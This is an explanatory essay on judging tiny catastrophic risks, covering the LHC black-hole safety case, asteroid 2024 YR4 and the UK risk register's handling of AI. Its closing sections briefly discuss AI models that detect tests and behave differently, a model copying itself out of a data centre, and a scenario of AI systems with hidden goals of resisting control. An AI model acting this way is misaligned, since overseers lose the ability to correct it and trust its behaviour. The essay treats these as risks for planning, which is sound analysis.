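A planner who refuses to round small probabilities down to zero needs another way to stop worrying about a scenario. When people feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, physicists tried to close the scenario by argument. Astronomers closed an asteroid impact scenario by observation, tracking the asteroid until almost none of its remaining possible paths hit the Earth.

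The collider argument had a forerunner in 1946, when physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated whether a bomb could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. They assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain, and still found that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. But they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

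### How the case for the collider changed

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides beams of protons. Each collision releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but in a far smaller space. Under general relativity, gravity between the colliding particles is much too weak to make a black hole. Some speculative theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity stronger at very short distances. In those theories, the LHC could produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

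*The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 law review article, traces the several reasons physicists gave not to worry and how one replaced another. In 1999, a panel assessing an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), called a collider powerful enough to be dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The panel assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that, with extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

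CERN therefore commissioned a new study from Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*. They accepted that the new theories implied black holes, but argued that these would evaporate at once. This relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that black holes lose energy by emitting what is now called Hawking radiation, and that the smallest lose it fastest. Most physicists accepted the prediction, but nobody had confirmed it by experiment. In 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had helped to establish it, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit the radiation. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to emit it.

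The first argument lost its basis within two years, and the second depended on Hawking's untested prediction that black holes evaporate. In 2008 Physics World reported that two critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. By then CERN had asked for a further review that was meant to hold even if Hawking was wrong.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The new review starts from the fact that nature already runs the experiment. Cosmic rays are particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted those with at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts, enough to match an LHC collision when they strike a proton in the atmosphere. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5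 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and has existed for 4.5 billion years, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions

About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned life. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme's collisions about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which is a bigger target, without destroying either.

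For some feared events, this count is enough. One was a "vacuum bubble", a region of empty space that drops to a lower energy state, then expands and destroys everything it reaches. The bubble would expand whatever its initial speed, so it doesn't matter whether a collider or a cosmic ray started it.

The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any black hole it made would fly onward at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth into space. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays would then show only that fast black holes are harmless.

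Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap in stages, beginning with electric charge. Black holes made from colliding quarks, the charged particles inside protons, would usually be charged too, and charged objects slow down as they travel through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones, and the Sun would stop any that the LHC could produce. If such black holes were stable, the Earth and the Sun would have been collecting them for billions of years without visible harm.

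That left black holes that are both stable and electrically neutral. To become neutral, a black hole would have to shed its charge by a quantum process that relies on much the same principles as Hawking radiation. Nobody has a consistent theory in which that process works and Hawking radiation doesn't, but Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating. A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It might hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it.

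They therefore needed denser targets. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. Either could stop a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from inside. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The remaining worry was a black hole that grows quickly in the Earth but too slowly in a dense star to have left any evidence. Its growth depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger. Giddings and Mangano calculated the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not significantly damage the Earth in the roughly five billion years the solar system has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would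 already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These two ranges cover every possible distance, and their overlap leaves some room for error.

In one version of the theory, with seven dimensions including time, a black hole would take at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but at most about 80 million years to consume a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun.

Neutron stars provided further evidence, but their magnetic fields turn away many cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays would hit the companion, and any neutral black holes made there could reach the neutron star because its magnetic field would not deflect them. The number that would reach it depends on how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are single protons, which astronomers had not settled.

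Five physicists reviewed the work for the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* and endorsed it. They valued it mainly for replacing plausible theory with observations of stars, but noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before it could be applied to much more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later redid the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy. The dismissal therefore covered only a range of energies, and a machine outside that range needs a new analysis.

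R. Plaga disputed the argument even for the LHC. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), he objected that some black holes might interact with matter more weakly than Giddings and Mangano had assumed, and so escape from white dwarfs as easily as from ordinary stars. Giddings and Mangano replied shortly before the collider was due to start, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they answered only some of his points. The same work also reports that John Ellis, one of CERN's reviewers, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Reviewers who are sure of the answer may check a reassuring calculation less carefully than an alarming one, though that doesn't make the physics wrong.

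### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to run the machine needs the probability without that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

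P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts argue that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

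Adding one in a million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population in the example, raises the expected loss from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500. The same correction hardly matters for an ordinary risk with a 10% chance of happening.

The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. A physical argument that rules out a disaster sets P(X | A) to zero but does not change the second term, so the conclusion that the disaster is impossible is only as secure as the argument.

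Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They divide the possible errors into a wrong theory, a wrong model built on a sound theory, and a wrong calculation. Los Alamos scientists used a wrong model eight years after the laboratory's reassuring report on the atmosphere. They left out reactions involving one form of lithium, so they expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

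One analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the chance of a disaster from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to estimate.

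After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody had known that during RHIC's first five years of operation.

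The white dwarf argument largely avoids this problem. If black holes were destroying distant white dwarfs, people on Earth would still be here to notice that old ones were missing. The LHC's years of safe operation are weaker evidence, since nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than the experts said. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but reply that a risk stated as one in a billion can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if that reasoning has a 90% chance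 of being wrong, the remaining 10% would still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

The weakest part of the estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Most mistakes in a safety report would leave the world as safe as before, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what figure to use for the LHC. Their one in a million is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from the collider. The formula does show that a single argument cannot justify an extremely small probability unless there is a separate reason to expect safety if it fails.

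Independent arguments can justify a very low risk estimate. Suppose two arguments each put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, it adds one in a billion to the risk, for a total of about two in a billion.

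The gain depends on the arguments being independent. If both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the second term cannot fall below about one in 10 million, about fifty times the total just calculated. Giddings and Mangano combine three arguments: that black holes evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their charge, and that dense stars have survived. The first two depend on similar quantum theory and could fail together. The third rests mainly on astronomy and well-tested physics, so it adds much more assurance than another theoretical reason for evaporation would.

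Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low and asked for a wider review by people from several disciplines, which had not taken place when CERN started the collider.

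### An asteroid that rose to 3% and fell to zero

Closing a scenario by observation leaves less to argue about. In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid some 40 to 90 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a city. Early measurements of its path allowed for a collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032. Sky at Night Magazine recorded how the estimate moved during the decisive week of February 2025:

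| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

The first figure came from NASA. The European Space Agency (ESA 2025) separately calculated a peak of 2.8%, still a record for an asteroid larger than 30 metres. Two days after its peak, the risk had fallen by more than nine-tenths, and on 25 February ESA put it at 0.001%.

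Astronomers had expected the rise in impact probability, although it looked ominous. After a few weeks of observation, they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere within a long, thin region when it crosses the Earth's orbit. As a simplification, suppose that region is a line a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,756 kilometres wide and covers 1.3% of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. New observations then cut the line to half its length. If the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2.6%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Otherwise, the chance drops to zero.

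Before the new observations, those two results are about equally likely, and their average is the original estimate of 1.3%. A correct probability can therefore rise several times before it collapses, and a run of increases gives no reason to expect another. The impact probability will often follow this pattern when an asteroid is going to pass fairly close, because the Earth stays inside the shrinking region until near the end.

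The 3% estimate for 2024 YR4 was not a false alarm. If a hundred asteroids were each correctly given a 3% chance of hitting Earth, about 97 of them should miss. A forecaster who reported zero for every such asteroid would have been right about 2024 YR4 but would eventually be badly wrong about another one.

Astronomers had also decided beforehand how to respond to a given probability of impact. On 27 January 2025 the estimate passed 1%, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The procedure, which was more than a decade old but had never been used, called for a warning and closer tracking. Both cost little compared with a mission to deflect the asteroid.

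Astronomers use the Torino scale to show how much attention an object deserves. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. Asteroid 2024 YR4 spent several weeks at level 3, which means that an object has at least a 1% chance of causing local destruction and merits astronomers' attention. The warning network ended its work on the asteroid when it dropped to level 0, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

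An asteroid that falls to level 0 stays on the risk list as long as some path to an impact, however improbable, still fits the observations. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) counted 1,743 objects on its risk list out of 37,365 known near-Earth asteroids, and nearly all of the listed ones were at level 0. NASA's automated system removes an object from its own table once no such path remains for the next century. Attention can therefore fall long before monitoring stops, and the decisions to reduce attention and to stop monitoring both depend on measurements rather than on how silly the threat sounds. Even after removal, the asteroid's orbit stays in the catalogue, and astronomers can list it again if later observations require it.

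Monitoring on this scale is expensive to set up but cheap per asteroid. NASA has budgeted about $1.2 billion for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find near-Earth objects. A survey searches the sky for all such objects at once, so each additional asteroid adds almost nothing to the cost. The scarce resource is time on the few instruments that can follow a faint object after the others have lost it.

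Astronomers needed such an instrument to settle the last question about 2024 YR4, which was whether it would hit the Moon. When it faded from view in spring 2025, they put the chance of a lunar impact on the same date in 2032 at 4.3%, and only the James Webb Space Telescope could still detect it. The asteroid's path did not change, but observations on 18 and 26 February 2026 measured it precisely enough for NASA (2026) to rule out an impact and predict that it would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface.

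Webb could matter even more for smaller asteroids. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), from the American Astronomical Society's research digest AAS Nova, describes a test with an imaginary 10-metre asteroid on the same path as 2024 YR4. Astronomers using Webb could establish that it would miss the Earth while they could still see it, whereas those using telescopes on the ground would lose sight of it too soon. New surveys should find hundreds of thousands more near-Earth objects, so demand for Webb's time is likely to grow.

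### What a scenario needs before it can be closed

Events of the kind the collider physicists feared had already happened naturally in enormous numbers, in places where a disaster would have left visible traces. Without that record, the physicists would have had only Hawking's untested prediction. The astronomers had an instrument that could settle the question. They also knew the laws of motion so well that each good measurement ruled out some of the asteroid's possible paths, and they had years to make those measurements before the possible impact.

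There is no comparable natural record for a severe loss of control over AI, so RAND had none to use when it tested the claim that AI cannot cause human extinction. The safe use of earlier AI systems is a poor substitute because later systems have different abilities, just as black holes made by the LHC would move at different speeds from those made by cosmic rays. Evidence like that from white dwarfs in the collider case would have to come from AI systems at least as capable as the feared one, running where people could see a failure and survive it.

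There is also no test yet that can rule out an AI risk scenario the way telescope observations can rule out an asteroid impact. A test can show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt to elicit the behaviour may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Unlike an asteroid under observation, some AI models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. A test that only shifts the probability of a scenario can still be worth paying for because of the value of information, but it leaves the scenario open.

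Narrower scenarios are easier to close. Suppose a company fears that an AI model will copy itself out of a data centre overnight. If the model's files take up a terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries at most one megabit per second, copying them would take about three months. That rules out an overnight escape if the limit works and there is no other way out, and engineers can check these two conditions separately. The company would have to repeat the calculation whenever it installed a faster connection or built a smaller model.

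## The UK's national risk register and its treatment of AI

Governments can rarely rule out a scenario as firmly as astronomers ruled out the 2032 asteroid impact, but they still have to decide what to plan for. The British government uses a written method that puts floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and epidemics on a single chart. The method includes rules for leaving scenarios out, and the coronavirus pandemic showed how such a method can go wrong.

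Officials produce a classified National Security Risk Assessment and then publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the UK government's guide, the July 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, for a total of 95 entries. The 2025 edition had 89.

### How a risk gets onto the register

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials consult experts in government, universities and industry to find candidate risks. Each risk has an "owner", usually a department, that must assess it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of the classified assessment's internal instructions, which explain how a new risk is added. A department writes a case for adding it, citing the original evidence. A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no existing entry covers, or is much more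 likely than the entries with similar consequences.

The owner describes the risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version that planners consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off essential services for several weeks. Using this kind of scenario for every risk keeps planners from comparing the worst case of one risk with the best case of another. Under the internal instructions, owners should base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, reliable data or historical precedent.

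Next, the owner estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is two years, because these threats change faster. For natural hazards and accidents, owners rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage.

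Impact has its own score from 1 to 5. It covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives deaths and economic cost as examples of how the scale works:

| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
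| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A risk can have a high score for impact and a low one for likelihood, as a national power cut does. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the risk owner's figures. Under the internal instructions, the risks highest on the chart are likely to need specific plans. For most of the others, planners rely on general preparations for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power.

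The scores can change a great deal without any disaster. The failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1, the lowest possible, in the 2025 edition and 5, the highest, in 2026. The government explained that further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services than planners had expected. If the score for something as familiar as the water supply can be this far off, a score for an event that has never happened could be at least as wrong.

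### Where scenarios drop out

Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, reported that the classified assessment left out anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The internal instructions give the same figure for the coming year, though they also print it as 0.00001%, which would be 1 in 10 million. (The correct percentage is 0.001%.)

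An attack could be included if the risk's owners had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. They did not have to show that its probability was above 1 in 100,000.

The general case against thresholds applies here too. If an event that would kill 68 million people, roughly the whole population of the UK, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, its expected loss is 680 deaths a year, yet it only just qualifies for the chart. At 1 in 150,000, the expected loss is still about 453 deaths a year, but the event is left off. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood and would kill 200 people is included, although its expected loss is at most 2 deaths a year.

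Besides low probability, the instructions allowed officials to exclude a scenario if it would not seriously challenge central government, if its effects resembled those of a more likely risk, if its description was too specific to assess, or if there was too little evidence to assess it. The instructions also discouraged near-duplicates and asked risk owners for generic scenarios, which gives some protection against splitting a danger into versions that are each too improbable to count.

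Officials called the excluded scenarios "risks under review" and set them aside to consider again later. This is weak monitoring unless somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. Gathering evidence matters most for scenarios excluded for lack of it, since they may otherwise stay out simply because nobody is looking into them. Hilton objected that the threshold assumes someone can estimate a risk reasonably accurately, so it forces assessors to exclude very uncertain risks on the basis of highly speculative numbers.

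Hilton reported that in 2019 the assessment went from looking five years ahead to two, which excluded dangers that were unlikely at first but growing. The government has since returned to five years for accidents and natural hazards. The current probability cut-off is less clear. The 2025 register mentions a threshold for inclusion but gives no number, and the 2026 guide sets no lower limit for its bottom band of "below 0.2%".

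If the old cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year still applies, that bottom band runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500 (0.2%) over five years. Two accidents could therefore get the same score even if one were forty times as likely as the other, whereas each higher band is only about five times as likely as the one below it.

The top impact score, 5, covers everything that kills more than 1,000 people. Hilton worked out that if the scale continued upwards in the same steps, the coronavirus pandemic would have scored 7 or 8. The death of everyone in the UK would score 11. All of these get a 5, so readers can't tell from the chart when one catastrophe is thousands of times worse than another.

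The reasonable worst-case scenario can also leave out catastrophes. Hilton found that officials appeared to choose difficult scenarios that the government could still reasonably prepare for. He cited the worst case for pandemic influenza, which officials had based on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". But planners also use these scenarios to measure the size of risks. If they limit a scenario to what the health service can manage, the chart won't show emergencies that would overwhelm the service.

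### The coronavirus underestimate

The register's 2017 edition, the last before the COVID-19 pandemic, had two main entries for human disease. One was pandemic influenza, which planners thought could infect half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. The other was "emerging infectious diseases", which they expected to kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread as widely as pandemic influenza, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

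The mistake was in the scenarios, not the 1 in 100,000 threshold, since new infectious diseases were already on the register. Planners had assumed that a new disease would cause a small outbreak and had considered nationwide spread only for influenza, so neither entry covered a coronavirus pandemic.

Leaving out the extreme version of a risk can remove nearly all of the expected loss while the risk stays on the list. Suppose that planners in 2017 had given a new respiratory disease a 1% chance each year of killing 200,000 people, which is an expected loss of 2,000 deaths a year. An outbreak that kills 100 people has an expected loss of only 5 deaths a year, even if it happens once every twenty years.

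Hilton attributed the low figure partly to reliance on recent events. The estimates drew on the 1918 influenza pandemic, the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the Ebola outbreak of 2013, but not on the cholera pandemics of the nineteenth century or earlier plagues. SARS was also caused by a coronavirus, and it killed nearly 800 people worldwide before health workers contained it. A planner who took SARS as typical would expect the next new coronavirus to cause only a small outbreak too.

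Civil servants told Hilton that the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence available at the time. He disagreed, citing academic papers, surveys of researchers and other assessments of global risks that had warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. His case is persuasive because planners only had to allow for a new disease that doctors failed to contain, not predict this particular virus.

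In the 2025 register, the UK government argues that a plan for influenza should have worked for similar diseases, because any new airborne disease is likely to share features with influenza, such as rapid spread and a lack of easy countermeasures. This argument has some merit, since both kinds of disease fill hospitals and keep staff off work. But according to Hilton, the health department's influenza strategy contained very little about slowing transmission beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and did not discuss lockdowns. The department had not updated its plans after a 2014 review of the evidence on restricting gatherings, or after a pandemic exercise called Cygnus.

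Hilton found that the influenza scenario affected stockpiles and vaccine development as well as strategy. He contrasted the pandemic plan with Thames Estuary 2100, a flood plan that sets out different responses for different rates of sea level rise, so its planners did not have to know in advance how fast the sea would rise.

### What the reviews found and what changed

The Lords committee that took Hilton's evidence published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. It found that the government paid too little attention to unlikely but catastrophic risks, did not look far enough ahead and kept too much of its assessment secret. The committee recommended an independent office for preparedness and resilience, led by a chief risk officer.

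In December 2022 the government announced a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office instead of creating that office, and promised an annual statement to Parliament. The horizon for accidents and natural hazards also went back from two years to five. The annual statement has continued, and according to Defence Online (2026), a minister delivered this year's alongside the updated register.

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded in her July 2024 report on the country's preparedness that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In her view, officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario and had planned more for coping with a disease than for stopping its spread. They had also neglected how risks interact, develop over the long term and affect vulnerable people. Hallett recommended moving from single reasonable worst-case scenarios to a range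 of scenarios for each kind of risk.

The government replied in January 2025. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for resilience, wrote in the 2025 register that the government had brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments and now had a cabinet committee on resilience, which he chaired. The government also said it was using multiple, more varied scenarios and could now update individual risks whenever the evidence changed. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes progress on the same reforms.

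The pandemic entry has changed the most. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) bases its pandemic scenario on an unknown pathogen, "disease X", where the scenario was previously based on an influenza-like illness. It gives such a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score, and assumes that up to half the population could develop symptoms.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is the agency's first separate comparison of health threats, and it uses the national register's method.

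Other weaknesses remain. The top impact score still starts at just over 1,000 deaths. The 2026 guide still defines risks by reasonable worst-case scenarios, though it warns that the share of people who fall ill in a pandemic could be higher or lower than half. The 2025 register shows the uncertainty around each score, which partly meets Hilton's request for a rating of the evidence. Hilton thought that the UK assessed risks very well compared with other countries.

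### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government instead classes AI as a chronic risk, which it defines as a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are also classed as chronic risks.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks but does not score their likelihood or impact, because the government considers such scores less useful for slow problems with many connected causes. For each risk, officials reviewed the research, used workshops or existing scenarios to explore how it might develop, and mapped how it could interact with other risks. This approach helps with AI because people can discuss a danger without first estimating its probability, but it leaves planners without a figure to compare with the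 risk of a flood.

The analysis of AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, job losses and an arms race between countries. It says AI could advance faster than safety measures and refers to the AI Security Institute's tests, but does not mention loss of control by name. The government describes the document as a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

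Whenever officials update the national register, risk owners have to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect their own acute risks. The owner of a cyber attack scenario, for example, has to consider that AI can make attacks faster and easier to launch.

This works well when people use AI to do something already on the list, but less well when an AI system itself causes the emergency. The 2025 register had no entry for loss of control, and none of the seven risks added in July 2026 covers it. Several of the new entries are related, including those for cyber attacks on data infrastructure and water supplies and a general category for digital failures.

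A sudden loss of control would also not fit the definition of a chronic risk. It might develop over years of training and deployment, but the emergency itself could unfold within hours. The 2025 register acknowledges that AI has implications for both chronic and acute risks, so the classification does not stop a department from proposing an acute scenario.

Under the published rules, it could still be hard to write a loss-of-control scenario that qualifies for the register. In the House of Lords debate *Superintelligent AI*, a member quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The official method would exclude that version if planners judged it highly unlikely. A milder version, in which an AI agent disrupts online services for a few days, might look too much like a cyber attack or digital failure to need its own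 entry. The register could then miss loss of control as it missed coronavirus, with the extreme version left out and the milder version covered by another entry.

The answer would also depend on whether planners classed the event as malicious. If they treated an AI system that resists control as an accident, they would assess it over five years and, under the old rule, would need a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 a year. If they treated it as an attack, they would assess it over two years and would need evidence of intent and capability. The official method has no separate category for a machine that acts against its operators' wishes when no person intends harm.

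There is a good case against a separate entry, because the government's general plans for power cuts, failed communications and mass casualties apply whatever the cause. If an AI system shut down part of the electricity network, hospitals would need generators just as they would after a storm. But these plans don't cover how to find and isolate copies of an AI system, or who has the authority to order a data centre to disconnect. The pandemic showed the same limitation, because plans for treating the sick did not include a way to slow the virus. The Cabinet Office's work since October on incidents involving AI agents could fill part of the gap for AI without a new entry.

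### The science department's AI risk register

Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss of control, alongside AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. His answer, published by Parallel Parliament, did not describe a scenario or give the risk a score, so it shows only that officials have recorded the risk.

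In his March reply to the question about coordination, published on Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan said that the AI Security Institute studies whether AI systems are developing abilities that could help them evade human control and how likely they are to act against their developers' intentions. He added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The work he described amounts to monitoring and early research, and he did not mention an emergency plan.

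An entry on the science department's register also does not by itself impose duties on AI companies. When the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing on loss of control, the UK had no law specifically about AI and relied on existing regulators.

An entry on the national register would require officials to agree on a reasonable worst-case scenario, to have experts challenge it, and to score it so that it could be compared with floods and pandemics. Published entries also list the capabilities the country would need to respond and recover. Businesses use these entries in their own planning, as do England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers.

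Listing a risk on the national register does not guarantee good preparation for it. Hilton found no central mechanism to ensure that departments drew up adequate plans, and the quality of those plans varied widely. Pandemic influenza had been one of the most prominent risks for years, yet the plan for it was inflexible and out of date.

A specialist register can also be useful because its staff can track technical developments and record possibilities too uncertain for the national chart. The health agency's new assessment does something similar for disease and complements the national register. But a specialist register compares loss of control only with other AI risks, so ministers cannot use it to judge whether loss of control deserves more money than flood defences.

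### Horizon scanning and the five AI scenarios

To look for emerging risks, government departments bring new evidence to the classified assessment, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the Government Office for Science organises work on the longer term. That office uses workshops and written scenarios to explore developments too uncertain to forecast.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, is the most detailed recent example for AI. The office worked with the science department and the AI Security Institute to update scenarios first developed in 2023. For the 2023 scenarios, it consulted more than 70 experts and identified five major uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would compete or cooperate.

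Each of the five uncertainties had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team tested every outcome against the others and removed the combinations that did not make sense, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the office reviewed the evidence again, treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all five scenarios.

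| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Safety and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Automates many digital tasks but remains weaker than people at key kinds of thinking | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Has similar abilities, but freely available models have nearly caught up with the best private ones | Misuse is widespread, and rogue systems are among the new threats |
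| Augmented Growth | Can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do, though people stay involved | International standards keep systems mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Has similar abilities, but displaces many office workers | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems have hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence |

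In the Take-Off scenario, developers give safety a lower priority as the United States and China race each other. AI systems accidentally acquire hidden goals during training, and by 2030 they can coordinate and have significant control over critical systems. The office also warns that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even if their abilities don't improve dramatically.

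It gives no likelihood for any scenario, so that officials will test policies against all of them. Probabilities could even distract from this, since a department might prepare only for the scenario that looked most likely. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene.

The office expects departments to do the monitoring themselves. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), it tells them to ask how they would know that one of these futures was approaching and what they would need to measure. These are the right questions, but every department can ask them without any one of them being responsible for watching for the Take-Off scenario.

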